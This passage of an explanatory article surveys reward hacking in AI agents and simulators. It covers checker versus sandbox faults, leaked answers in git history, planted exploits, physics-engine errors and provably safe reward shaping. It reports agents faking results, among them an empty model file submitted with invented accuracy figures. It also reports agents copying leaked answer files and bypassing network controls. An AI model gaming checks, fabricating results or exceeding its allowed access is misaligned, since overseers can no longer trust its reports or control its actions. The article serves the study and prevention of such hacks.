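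But some of the sequence manipulation also depended on the sandbox. In one case, an agent was supposed to train and evaluate a model. It read the submission checker, saw that the checker never loaded the model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures. Hiding the checker would have made this hack harder for the agent to find, and a checker that loaded the model would have rejected the empty file.

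The cause is clearer in another case, where an agent had to extract certain records from a large log. It found a file left over from the grading setup that already listed them, and copied the list. When Thaman removed that file from the sandbox, the same agent solved the task honestly.

Thaman also repaired the whole benchmark in four ways, first separately and then together. This applies attribution by repair to a large set of tasks instead of a single hack.

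| Repair | What it changes | Exploit rate | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 6.5% | |
| Hardened evaluation boundaries | Checker and sandbox | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| Reduced file access | Sandbox | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Verification of each step | Checker | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Randomized intermediate outputs | Checker and sandbox | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| All four | Checker and sandbox | 0.8% | 87.7% |

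Task success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8% after all four repairs, so the agents had mostly not needed the exploits to succeed.

The two largest reductions, 41.5% and 36.9%, are not the checker's share and the sandbox's share, because the hardened boundaries change both. They include strict parsing of the agent's output, which changes the checker, as well as protected files and a grader outside the sandbox, which change what the agent can reach. A cleaner comparison is between reduced file access and step verification. Their exploit rates differ by only 0.3 percentage points, so this benchmark gives little reason to blame either the checker or the sandbox more.

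The four separate reductions add up to 131%, so some exploits must have been preventable by more than one of the repairs. Those exploits can't be attributed to the checker or the sandbox alone.

The exploit rate also depends on how hard the honest work is. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat, and all 13 models had higher exploit rates on them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.8%, although the second increase is too small to be significant by itself.

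### Answers left on the disk

Many coding tasks come from the history of real software projects. A designer copies a project's repository, resets it to a version from before a bug was fixed, and asks the agent to fix the bug. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that the version-control system Git doesn't delete later versions when someone does this. The real fix may still be on the disk unless the designer also cleans up the stored history.

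Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, measured how much a leak of this general kind can matter in training. In their CodeWorld environment, an agent must add a feature to a program and earns a reward of 1 only if all required tests pass. In one early run, agents recovered existing code from places such as build folders, package archives and caches in 12.33% of all attempts and in 42.84% of those with a positive reward. The researchers then removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files.

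Better tests would not have prevented these hacks, because the recovered code was a reference implementation of the feature, which a perfect test suite should accept. All these hacks therefore come from the sandbox, but the 42.84% is from one environment before its repair and is weak evidence about coding tasks in general.

The same project also had a serious fault in a checker. For a set of office tasks, a language model helped to grade the agent's work. One attempt received the full reward of 1.0 even though the system had rejected the agent's output as malformed 90 times in 144 turns. Training on these tasks collapsed repeatedly, and neither penalizing each error nor shortening the attempts prevented further collapses. Training became stable after Zhang and colleagues also began ending an attempt with zero reward at the first malformed call. The checker was certainly rewarding bad work,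 but it isn't clear that the agent was exploiting anything, and Zhang and colleagues discuss the problem separately from reward hacking.

Removing leaked answers can be difficult. In preliminary experiments for *AuraForge* (2026), a project that builds training tasks for secure programming, researchers hid the commits (saved versions) that contained the reference solution. Agents still exploited the rest of the history, because a feature usually develops over many commits. They also recovered packages from local copies, including some in the software environment that ran the agent.

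Gui went further and tried to remove every route to the answer. The study used 20 hard tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM projects, in a sandbox with no network access and no later repository history. Eight models attempted each task three times. Nearly all the models still looked for the answer, in the repository's history, in Git's internal storage or elsewhere on the disk, and at least one model did so on every task but two. Claude Opus 4.8, tested as a baseline, showed one suspicious pattern, on a task where inspecting installed packages is normal.

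These are attempts, not successful hacks, so we can't use them to estimate what share of rewards comes from leaks. They do show that repairing a sandbox may remove the reward for a behavior without removing the behavior. Gui's explanation is that the models learned to search for answers in training environments that leaked them. The *Maco-RL* results make this plausible, but Gui tested finished models and could not check how they had learned to do this. Some of the counted actions, such as listing installed libraries, may also have had legitimate purposes.

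A designer who blocks the network is also making an assumption about the environment. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) reports that agents in some of OpenAI's internal evaluations bypassed network controls while searching for material related to their task. None of the evaluation frameworks the paper compares fully prevents this kind of access misuse.

### Hacks that researchers planted

If researchers plant the faults themselves, they know where each one is. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, added a simulated file system to text games and put four kinds of hack in it. They then recorded how often 12 models used each kind at least once in a series of three games:

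- a bug in the game's code, with the code visible to the agent: 34.8%
- a file with the opponent's private instructions: 17.5%
- a file with the solution: 12.7%
- a file whose text the opponent would see on its next turn: 3.8%

The 34.8% is not a rate for checker faults, although the first kind sounds like a fault in the checker and the other three like faults in the sandbox. By the definitions used in the previous sections, four of the five games with planted bugs have the bug in the environment. Only Sudoku has a bug in the check for winning, which ignores zeros on the board. In the others, the bug is in the rules or in what the game reveals. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player can put a larger disk on a smaller one.

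The rates also depend on how well the researchers hid the files. Roth and colleagues varied this in the word game Wordle, from telling the agent where the solution was to encrypting it among many other files. The models cheated less as the solution became harder to find. Two of the five models cheated every time when told the location and never at any harder level. The 12.7% for solution files therefore depends on where the researchers hid them as well as on the models' behavior.

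### Why the shares differ

We can't combine these studies' numbers into an overall share, even if each count is accurate, because they count different things. Bercovich and colleagues count attempts that passed the tests after a request to cheat. Thaman counts suspicious actions, including some in runs that solved the task correctly. Gui counts searches that could not succeed, and Zhang and colleagues looked at one kind of leak in one training run.

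The split also depends on the openings each benchmark's designer left. Short, visible tests encourage solutions that pass without doing the task, and strict tests with an uncleaned repository encourage copying. Fixing either the checker or the sandbox raises the other's share of the remaining hacks, even if the other hasn't changed. Suppose 60 of 100 hacks come from copied answers and 40 from weak tests. If cleaning the repository stops 55 of the copies and changes nothing else, weak tests account for 40 of the remaining 45 hacks, or 89%.

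Training can also change the mix. In one of Deng and colleagues' environments, the prompt showed some example tests, and a program could earn full reward by passing only those. At first, most programs that did so were honest but incorrect attempts, and programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer. The hard-coded answers became dominant during training, so a count at the start would have made them look like a minor problem.

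## How do states that designers thought impossible become reachable?

States that designers thought impossible usually become reachable because the designers assumed something that the environment does not enforce. In the real world, walls are solid and nobody can gain energy by twitching. A simulator has such properties only as far as its programmers built them in, often approximately. The soft ball in the first section was invented, but researchers have documented many real examples.

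### Bodies that overlap

A physics simulator advances time in short steps, often a few milliseconds long, and runs its contact solver at each step. Under the strictest rule, hard contact, bodies never overlap, and they push on each other only while they touch.

MuJoCo, a simulator common in robotics research, relaxes this rule with soft contacts, which let bodies sink into each other slightly and then push them apart. The *Computation* chapter of its documentation gives two main reasons. Real materials deform a little under pressure, so some overlap may be more realistic than none. Hard contact with friction also leads to NP-hard problems, which no known method can solve quickly in every case.

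Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model*, the documentation of a simulator that follows MuJoCo's convention, gives the formula for this push. If φ measures the overlap and φ̇ is its rate of change, the solver aims for the acceleration

a = −bφ̇ − kφ.

This is the equation of a damped spring. The kφ term drives the overlap back toward zero, and the bφ̇ term stops it from bouncing. But a spring pushes back only while it is compressed, so a finger that keeps pressing on a ball comes to rest slightly inside it, and pressing harder pushes the finger deeper.

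How quickly a solver removes an overlap also matters, because the bodies separate at a speed of roughly the overlap divided by the removal time. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in robot benchmarks. With the RoboTwin benchmark's settings, the PhysX engine removes an overlap within a single 4-millisecond step, so an overlap of 21.5 millimeters produces a speed of about 5.4 meters per second. MuJoCo's default settings spread the removal over about 39 milliseconds, which gives 0.56 meters per second for the same overlap.

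In one RoboTwin episode, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 meters per second, and it flew out, although the robot was not touching it and it had not overlapped the basket's wall. In the episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the pieces that supposedly overlapped were typically 15 millimeters apart.

They traced the false contacts to a fixed threshold in PhysX. When the engine computes the distance between two shapes, it treats triangles below a certain size as having no area. In the version RoboTwin uses, that limit is about 1.7 square centimeters. Small pieces of a thin wall fall below it, so the engine reports contacts that don't exist. A later version uses a much smaller threshold, and none of the 20 false contacts they tested occurred in it.

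These launches mostly hurt the policies. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures included a launch. But 19 of its successes also did, and 10 of those became failures when the researchers replayed the same actions with a gentler separation, so the error had sometimes turned a failure into a success. Zhou and colleagues tested policies that had already finished training, so we don't know whether an agent trained in this simulator would learn to cause launches.

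Agents have learned to use contact errors elsewhere. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams in MuJoCo to play hide-and-seek. After a preparation phase, the hiders earned 1 at each step if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The seekers learned to climb into shelters using movable ramps. Dharna and colleagues recount that the hiders then learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, which forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. This probably worked because a soft wall resists with limited force, which a push from the right direction can overcome.

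The seekers also found a way around locked ramps. An agent in this game can apply a force to itself even when it is not standing on the ground, so a seeker could climb from a locked ramp onto a box, grab the box, and move both itself and the box. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders' defense against ramps to be the last new strategy. The seekers learned to "surf" on boxes only after 380 million episodes, so someone who stopped training at 200 million would probably have concluded that locking the ramps kept seekers out.

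Simulated creatures have also gained energy from the floor. Lehman and colleagues describe a project that evolved soft robots made of small cells. A robot's lowest cells could pass into the ground between two time steps without the simulator detecting a collision, and the physics engine pushed them back up at the next step. A real floor returns at most the energy used to press into it, but these cells got below the surface without doing that work, so the push added energy. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

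### Time steps that are too long

The soft robots could do this because their time steps were long. To save computation, the simulator used longer steps for robots with fewer cells, and evolution favored bodies with only a few cells. The designers had in effect let the robots' bodies determine the step length, though they probably thought of it as a property of the simulator. They fixed the problem by raising the minimum size, increasing the damping at the ground, and changing the formula for the step length.

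With a long enough step, a body can pass right through a wall, an error known as *tunneling*. Suppose a simulator looks for overlaps only at the end of each step. A body moving at speed v travels a distance vh during a step of length h. If the wall has thickness w and the body has length L along its direction of travel, the body can be entirely in front of the wall at one check and entirely behind it at the next when

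vh > w + L.

A ball 10 millimeters wide has to travel more than 15 millimeters in one step to get completely past a wall 5 millimeters thick. At RoboTwin's step of 4 milliseconds, that requires a speed above 3.75 meters per second. Halving the step doubles the speed required. If the ball ends a step partly inside the wall, half the required speed can be enough, because a solver that separates bodies by the shortest route pushes the ball out on the far side once it is more than halfway through.

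The can in the basket went from almost a standstill to 22 meters per second, or 8.8 centimeters per step, though a designer might think nothing in the task moves that fast. At that speed, an object 6 centimeters wide can skip a wall 1 centimeter thick. One simulator error can therefore accelerate an object enough for another error to let it pass through a wall.

Shorter time steps help prevent bodies from intersecting but take more computing time. MuJoCo's documentation calls the time step perhaps the most important parameter a user can adjust and says the right range depends on the model. Some research methods guarantee that no step ends with bodies intersecting, but Zhou and colleagues note that PhysX and MuJoCo do not.

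### Rounding, drift and overflow

Even without any contact, a simulator can create energy through small errors that accumulate. The simplest way to advance a simulation, called the explicit Euler method, computes the next position from the current velocity and the next velocity from the current acceleration. For a weight oscillating on an ideal spring at ω radians per second, each step of length h multiplies the energy by

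1 + (ωh)².

The true factor is 1. With steps of 1 millisecond, the energy of a weight that completes one cycle per second grows by about 4% each second, which a designer might not notice. At ten cycles per second, it grows about 51-fold each second.

This is why quick movements are a good place to look for such errors. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim, simulating their motion with a simple Euler method that worked well for typical movement. Lehman and colleagues report that some creatures twitched small body parts rapidly, and the accumulated errors propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

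MuJoCo doesn't offer the explicit method, but its other methods also differ in stability. Its documentation describes a complicated pendulum whose simulation quickly diverges under two of them, including the one it recommends for most models. The pendulum loses energy under a third method and conserves it well under a fourth. Whether an agent can reach a very fast state may therefore depend on a single setting outside the reward code.

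Overflow is more abrupt. A computer stores many numbers in a fixed amount of space, and a number too large for its space may wrap around. For example, an unsigned 16-bit integer can hold values up to 65,535, and adding 1 to that gives 0.

In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design software that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. A good solution stops the aircraft quickly without putting too much force on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. The algorithm produced almost perfect scores suspiciously early, even for heavy bombers. Lehman and colleagues explain that it had found solutions that produced forces so large that the calculation overflowed and sometimes recorded them as zero.

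Someone reading the scoring rule could have seen that zero force would earn an excellent score. They might understandably have dismissed this as a state that no landing could produce, since something has to stop the plane.

### How often physics engines go wrong

Three recent studies counted errors in physics simulation, though each of them counted something different.

Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023), in *PHYFU*, tested four physics engines by fuzzing, or feeding a program many automatically generated inputs. One test relied on the fact that, in a simple enough system under fixed forces, two different starting states can't lead to the same final state. If a simulation violated this, it was wrong. They tried 10,000 inputs in each of eight combinations of engine and scenario, and 5,932 inputs, about 7% of the total, produced incorrect results. More than 20 others caused crashes. Many of the incorrect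 results may share a cause, so 5,932 isn't a count of bugs. The researchers also assumed no friction, which excludes much of what robots do with their hands and feet.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, collected 500 video clips of physics failures, mostly from games that people had discussed on YouTube and Reddit. They sorted the failures into 17 categories. The clips included violations of gravity (40%), such as a police car hovering over a street, violations of Newton's laws (28.2%) and failures of collision detection (13.2%). Like the counts of published reward hacks, these percentages reflect only what people thought was worth posting.

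The same study tested whether software could spot the failures. The best method judged 69.2% of clips correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, since half the clips were faulty. Designers therefore can't count on a model that watches videos to catch nearly all impossible states.

Zhou and colleagues come closest to measuring a rate because they monitored every physics step in ordinary benchmark episodes. The table shows how many episodes contained a contact error that set an object moving.

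| Benchmark | Engine | Episodes | With such an error | Fastest object (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | PhysX | 2,060 | 80 (3.9%) | 21.8 |
| RoboDojo | PhysX | 40 | 7 (17.5%) | 6.3 |
| LIBERO | MuJoCo | 400 | 2 (0.5%) | 1.6 |
| RoboCasa | MuJoCo | 300 | 5 (1.7%) | 1.2 |

The tasks and policies differ from row to row, so the table alone doesn't show that MuJoCo is more reliable. In a better comparison, the researchers placed the same can at 300 positions in the same basket, with no robot present. PhysX with RoboTwin's settings threw the can out of 91% of the positions, and MuJoCo with its default settings threw it out of 5%. When the researchers limited the speed at which PhysX separates bodies to 0.1 meters per second, it never threw the can out.

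History may explain part of this difference. *ComFree-Sim* (2026), a paper on a newer simulator, notes that early engines such as PhysX and Bullet came mainly from animation and games, where motion has to look plausible but contact forces need not be accurate.

None of the three studies measured how many errors an agent could turn into reward. The error rates from ordinary episodes could easily underestimate this, because the policies in those episodes were not choosing actions to cause errors.

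### Boundaries, resets and respawns

Agents can also reach unintended states when the physics is correct but the rules don't prevent those states. After hiders ran away from the unbounded hide-and-seek area, Baker and colleagues gave a reward of −10 to agents that went too far outside a square 18 meters wide. This penalty discourages leaving but doesn't prevent it. An analysis of reachable states must therefore include positions outside the square unless solid walls block them, and the ramps showed that those walls were not entirely solid.

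Resets, which put the environment into a starting state, can create impossible states directly. LIBERO comes with 2,000 stored starting states, and in 650 of them Zhou and colleagues found objects inside the floor or the table, up to 37.7 millimeters deep. The simulator, MuJoCo, pushed them out at up to 1.83 meters per second before the robot had touched anything. The objects came to rest before the policy acted, so the scores hardly changed. But if the reward code had scored object speed from the first step, it would have rewarded the robot for doing nothing.

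In many games, a character that dies reappears somewhere else. Krakovna's list of reward hacks includes a program that played Bubble Bobble and let its character die because that got it to the respawn point faster than moving there. A jump like this also breaks assumptions about how fast an agent can move. Suppose reward code estimates speed by dividing the change in position by the time between steps. If a respawn moves an agent 10 meters in a 0.02-second step, the code computes a speed of 500 meters per second, even if the agent can't run faster than 5.

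A rule that ends episodes can also keep states out of reach, and designers may forget that it does. For example, when a simulated humanoid is trained to walk forward as fast as possible, the episode commonly ends if its torso drops below a certain height. This saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without the rule, if a robot walked well for ten seconds and then thrashed on the ground, the penalties for wasted energy would count against the earlier good steps.

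A team led by Sumeet Batra used an algorithm that looks for many different ways of walking, not only the fastest. It described each gait by the proportion of time that each foot touched the ground, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The algorithm tried to find a gait for every combination of values, but the researchers thought some combinations were unreachable. They told Dharna and colleagues that a walker whose feet never touch the ground "does not make sense."

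Then they removed the height rule. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself forward with its hips while holding its torso and hands in the air. Each foot touched the ground close to 0% of the time. An earlier evolutionary algorithm had found a similar gait for a six-legged robot, which flipped onto its back and moved quickly without using its feet.

The simulator's physics had always allowed this gait. The researchers' intuition assumed walking, and the height rule had ensured that the robot could earn reward only by something like walking. The discovery did no harm here, but suppose a designer wants light footsteps and divides the humanoid's speed by the proportion of time its feet are on the ground. A humanoid that moves at 2 meters per second with a proportion of 0.5 scores 4, while one that slides along at 0.5 meters per second with a proportion of 0.01 scores 50.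 The formula is safe only as long as the height rule, which another programmer wrote, stays in place to prevent sliding.

### What the reward code reads

Reward code often can't measure what the designer cares about, so it reads a variable that normally goes with it. The designer then assumes, without stating it, that the two always go together.

In the Minecraft example from the second section, the recipe-book glitch broke the rule that an item in the inventory must have been obtained properly. The agent first learned to imitate many human gameplay videos, then trained with rewards for obtaining items on the way to better tools. It learned to trigger the reward for a crafting table without making one. But crafting a wooden pickaxe requires a real crafting table, so the agent got stuck near the beginning. The researchers thought this was the main reason that training from this model failed.

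A second version of the agent did not get stuck exploiting the glitch. Its additional training used only the first minutes of human games, in which players reliably make crafting tables and simple tools. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers' explanation is that this agent was already good at making real items. An agent that often reaches the later rewards would give them up by exploiting the glitch, and would gain only a small immediate reward. Both agents had the same reward code and could reach the same state, but only the first had a reason to keep returning to it.

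Robot benchmarks rely on similar rules. Zhou and colleagues found that RoboTwin's success checks use how far the robot has been commanded to open its gripper. An open command is a good sign that the robot has released an object, as long as objects fall from open grippers. On a different benchmark, RoboLab, they found objects that did not fall. In one episode, a plate rose 10 centimeters while touching a single finger of a fully open gripper. An automatic rule flagged 179 of 4,800 RoboLab episodes as possible cases. The researchers checked 20 of these by eye, and in 10 the object stuck to the gripper or passed through it.

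To find this kind of problem, an analyst has to check whether the environment can produce the variable's value without the event occurring. In Minecraft, this means studying the inventory code.

### Simulators that are themselves learned

Some environments are neural networks trained to predict what a game or a machine will do next. Such a *world model* can be much faster than the original, but it has no hand-written rules to exclude impossible states. It returns a prediction for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data.

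In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a world model on the video game Doom. One network compressed each image into a short list of numbers, and a second network predicted how the numbers would change. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model to survive while monsters shot fireballs at it. The controller found a way of moving that, in some runs, stopped the monsters from shooting at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. The real game doesn't let players do either, so a policy like this fails there.

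Ha and Schmidhuber, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, gave two reasons. One is that the policy visits states unlike the training data, where the model's predictions are wrong. The other is that the controller received the second network's internal state, a little like a player reading the game engine's memory, and could look for movements that manipulated that state.

Training an agent in a world model tends to make the model's errors matter more, because the agent seeks out states where the model overestimates the reward it can get. Underestimates do little damage, since the agent avoids those states. A world model that is accurate on 99% of recorded play may therefore be wrong in most of the states where a trained agent spends its time.

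### Ariane 5

The best-known case of a supposedly impossible value occurred in conventional software on a real rocket. On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 veered off its path and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces this to software in the units that measure the rocket's movements. Engineers had taken that software almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

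The software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It then converted the value to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4 did, so the value became too large and the conversion failed. The unit's computer then shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and failed in the same way.

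The engineers had looked for this kind of error. Their analysis identified seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected only four because protection takes computing time and they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the other three unprotected, reasoning that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. In the terms of the first section, they treated three warnings as false alarms based on an assumption about the environment. For the horizontal bias, that assumption held for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5.

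The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the units. This failure was much easier to catch than a reward hack, because nothing was searching for the bad state. The rocket reached it by following its planned course, so checking that course alone would have been enough.

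Closed-loop testing could also have exposed the error. Engineers ran many simulations of the complete flight, but they replaced the two measuring units with software stand-ins, partly because they believed the real units had already been proven on Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, a ground test that fed a real unit with signals from the predicted flight would have revealed the failure. The calculation that failed helped to align the units before launch, and on Ariane 5 it served no purpose after liftoff.

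## What can be established about a reward from its code alone?

An analyst can find some faults in reward code without looking at the simulator, because faults such as a flipped sign or a check that accepts an empty answer are wrong in any environment. The code can also be enough to prove that an extra reward never changes which policy is best. But a hack made of many ordinary steps usually depends on what the environment allows. Published checks of machine-written reward code mostly confirm that it runs, and no tool from 2025 or 2026 seems to prove anything about the rewards it returns for all inputs.

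### Faults that show in the code

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained language models to write text that people preferred, such as text with positive sentiment. They combined a score for the text with a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from natural language. A code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have led to incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model stayed close to natural language while learning to write text with negative sentiment. The researchers described the result as "maximally bad output".

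A check on the size of the reward would have missed the flipped sign, because a score between −1 and 1 stays in that range when its sign flips. To find the fault, an analyst also needs to know whether the designer wants the reward to rise or fall with the score. If the rule is that the reward must never fall when the score rises and nothing else changes, the analyst can test the formula alone, and the result holds for any environment.

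Missing limits are easier to find because they can be seen from the code alone. For example, the fingertip reward 1/(d + 0.01) would grow without limit as d approached zero if the 0.01 were removed, although how small d can get still depends on the simulator.

A check that accepts an empty answer is a more definite fault. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort, with tests that measured whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. A typical check of this kind in Python would be:

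```python
def in_order(output):
    return all(a <= b for a, b in zip(output, output[1:]))
```

Suppose a reward function checks a sorting program by comparing each number in the output with the next one. An empty list has no pairs to compare, so the function returns True. It also returns True for the list [7], whatever numbers the program was supposed to sort, because it never reads the original list. An analyst can look for this fault by checking whether one fixed output passes for every input. The analyst doesn't need a simulator to confirm the hack, because a program can always return an empty list. Requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input would fix the check.

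Formal proof tools have a similar weakness when researchers use them to compute rewards. In *Re:Form* (2025), a language model wrote specifications for existing programs, which state what a program requires of its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. The model earned a reward if a verifier proved that the program met the specification, and it learned to write specifications so weak that they were trivially true. *Re:Form* also rewarded specifications at least as strong as a reference. *SpecRL* (2026) instead gives zero reward for annotations such as "ensures true", which every program satisfies, and "requires false", which no input satisfies.

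If a designer writes an environment assumption that no state satisfies, an analyzer can likewise prove any reward bound, because there are no states left to check.

### Extra rewards that never change the best policy

An agent rewarded only at a distant goal may never find the goal by trial and error. Designers therefore add shaping rewards, such as one for moving closer, but these can change which policy is best. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of shaping that always leaves the best policy unchanged. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on their paper of the same name, gives the definition and a proof.

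The designer first chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state. It might be minus the distance to the goal, so that states closer to the goal have a higher potential. The shaping reward for a step from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. This is *potential-based shaping*. Over an episode that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

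[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts that. Nearly everything cancels, and after T steps the sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks toward zero as the episode goes on, leaving −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, which matters because training rarely finds the best policy.

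The argument doesn't depend on how one state leads to the next. It holds even in a simulator that wrongly throws cans out of baskets, because a sudden jump changes the potential once and the terms still cancel. For this kind of reward code, an analyst doesn't need to know which states are reachable.

The guarantee has conditions. If γ is 1, every policy must eventually reach a final state where rewards stop, and the potential of that state must be zero. Time limits need care for a similar reason. If an episode stops after T steps and the code uses the ordinary potential of the last state, γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the total, so the agent can gain by being in a state with high potential when time runs out.

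Individual steps can look suspicious even when the code meets all the conditions. Suppose γ is 0.99, the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and a robot stands still 50 meters away. Each step earns it a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−50) + 50 = 0.5, so it seems to be rewarded for doing nothing. These rewards add up to a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, but a robot that goes straight to the goal also gets 50, so standing still has no advantage.

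The idea is older than its use in reinforcement learning. *Reward Shaping*, a chapter of online notes, credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975, and Devlin and Kudenko with a 2012 extension to potentials that change over time.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses a language model to rate each state from 0 to 1 and takes the rating as the potential for reward shaping. A bad rating may slow learning, but it doesn't change the optimal policy. According to the paper, this guarantee no longer strictly holds if more than about 1% of the model's outputs are malformed or out of range. The guarantee also requires a state to have the same rating when it ends one step and when it begins the next. If the code queries the model twice and gets different ratings, the shaping terms don't cancel.

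### Why analysis of the code alone assumes the worst environment

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a shaping reward isn't potential-based, it changes the optimal policy for some combination of environment and base reward. Their proof relies on an assumption about which transitions are possible, and *Reward Shaping* mentions a similar result under weaker assumptions.

In the simplest case, γ is 1 and episodes end in a final state. An agent in state s can go to the end directly or pass through another state s′ first. Suppose the direct route earns 3 in shaping rewards and the detour earns 5. An adversary can then build an environment with only these two routes and a base reward 1 higher for the direct route. Shaping changes the optimal route in this environment from the direct one to the detour.

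The adversary fails only if both routes earn the same shaping reward for every choice of s and s′. In that case

F(s, end) = F(s, s′) + F(s′, end).

If we define Φ(s) as −F(s, end), this becomes F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The shaping reward was therefore potential-based after all.

An analyst who sees only the code has to allow for the worst possible environment. The converse doesn't show that a given shaping reward does harm in the designer's own simulator, which may not offer the detour. An analyst who knows the environment can therefore approve more rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterizing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies in a particular task.

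Most machine-written rewards don't have the safe form. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* points out that the theorem doesn't cover Eureka, the GPT-4 reward-writing system from the first section, or Text2Reward, a similar system. It recommends using potentials or explaining why a task needs something more general. That seems sensible for shaping rewards, but a base reward has to specify the task, which no potential can do.

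### Loops made of ordinary steps

A correct bound on the reward for each step can still fail to reveal a hack. Suppose a robot moves one meter per step. It earns 1 for each step toward a goal, nothing for each step away, and 10 for arriving, which ends the episode.

A robot one meter from the goal can arrive in one step and earn 11. It can also back away two meters and return, which earns 2 in four steps. Six of these cycles earn 12, more than arriving does. The best possible reward for one step is 11, and every step in the loop earns either 0 or 1, so no single step looks abnormal. The boat in CoastRunners exploited the same weakness.

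Whether the loop is worthwhile depends on several facts outside the reward code:

- **Movement.** On a one-way track the robot can't back away, so the loop doesn't exist.
- **Episode length.** In 20 steps the robot can complete only five cycles, which earn 10, less than arriving. In 100 steps it can complete 24 cycles and then arrive, for a total of 59.
- **Discounting.** With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, going back and forth forever is worth about 49.5, compared with 11 for arriving at once. With γ = 0.9 it is worth only about 4.5. The loop wins when γ is above roughly 0.96.

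This happened with a simulated bicycle in the 1990s. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, whom Klassen quotes, rewarded an agent for riding toward a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

Language models make similar mistakes when they write rewards. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote shaping rewards for small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, which looks harmless but adds up to 1 over 50 steps. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time.

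An analyst can still tell from the code whether a loop would earn reward. In the robot example, moving one meter away and one meter back always earns 1 in total, so any round trip that the environment permits earns a positive total reward. A search for such round trips would also produce false alarms, because a walking robot repeats the same leg positions at every stride and the designer wants it to earn a reward each time.

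The obvious repair is to subtract 1 for each meter of retreat. Without discounting, this is potential-based shaping with minus the distance as the potential, and every round trip earns zero. With γ = 0.99, the formula must also include the discount factor. If the designer leaves it out, moving two meters closer and then two meters back earns 1 + 0.99 − 0.9801 − 0.9703, or about 0.04. This error is small, but generated code tends to omit such details. Wang, Tang and colleagues note that their generated rewards do not enforce the discount correction.

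Another repair is to compare each attempt with the best earlier one. *COBALT* (2026) does this for a language model that revises a program over several turns. Part of the reward is 0.1 × (new pass rate − best earlier pass rate). A model that passes 40% of the tests, drops to 20% and returns to 40% loses 0.02 for the drop and earns nothing from this term for the recovery. In the paper's preliminary experiments, a reward that rose continuously with the pass rate encouraged models to keep producing partially correct programs.

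### Why almost any imperfect reward is hackable

A proof that a reward can't be hacked at all would be better still, but the theorem by Skalse and colleagues from the first section rules out such a proof in nearly all cases when the policy set includes every randomized policy.

A policy's expected return is linear in its discounted visit counts, since it is the sum of those counts, each multiplied by a fixed reward. If we treat the counts as the coordinates of a point on a map, the return is like the height above that point of a tilted plane that rises at a constant rate in one direction.

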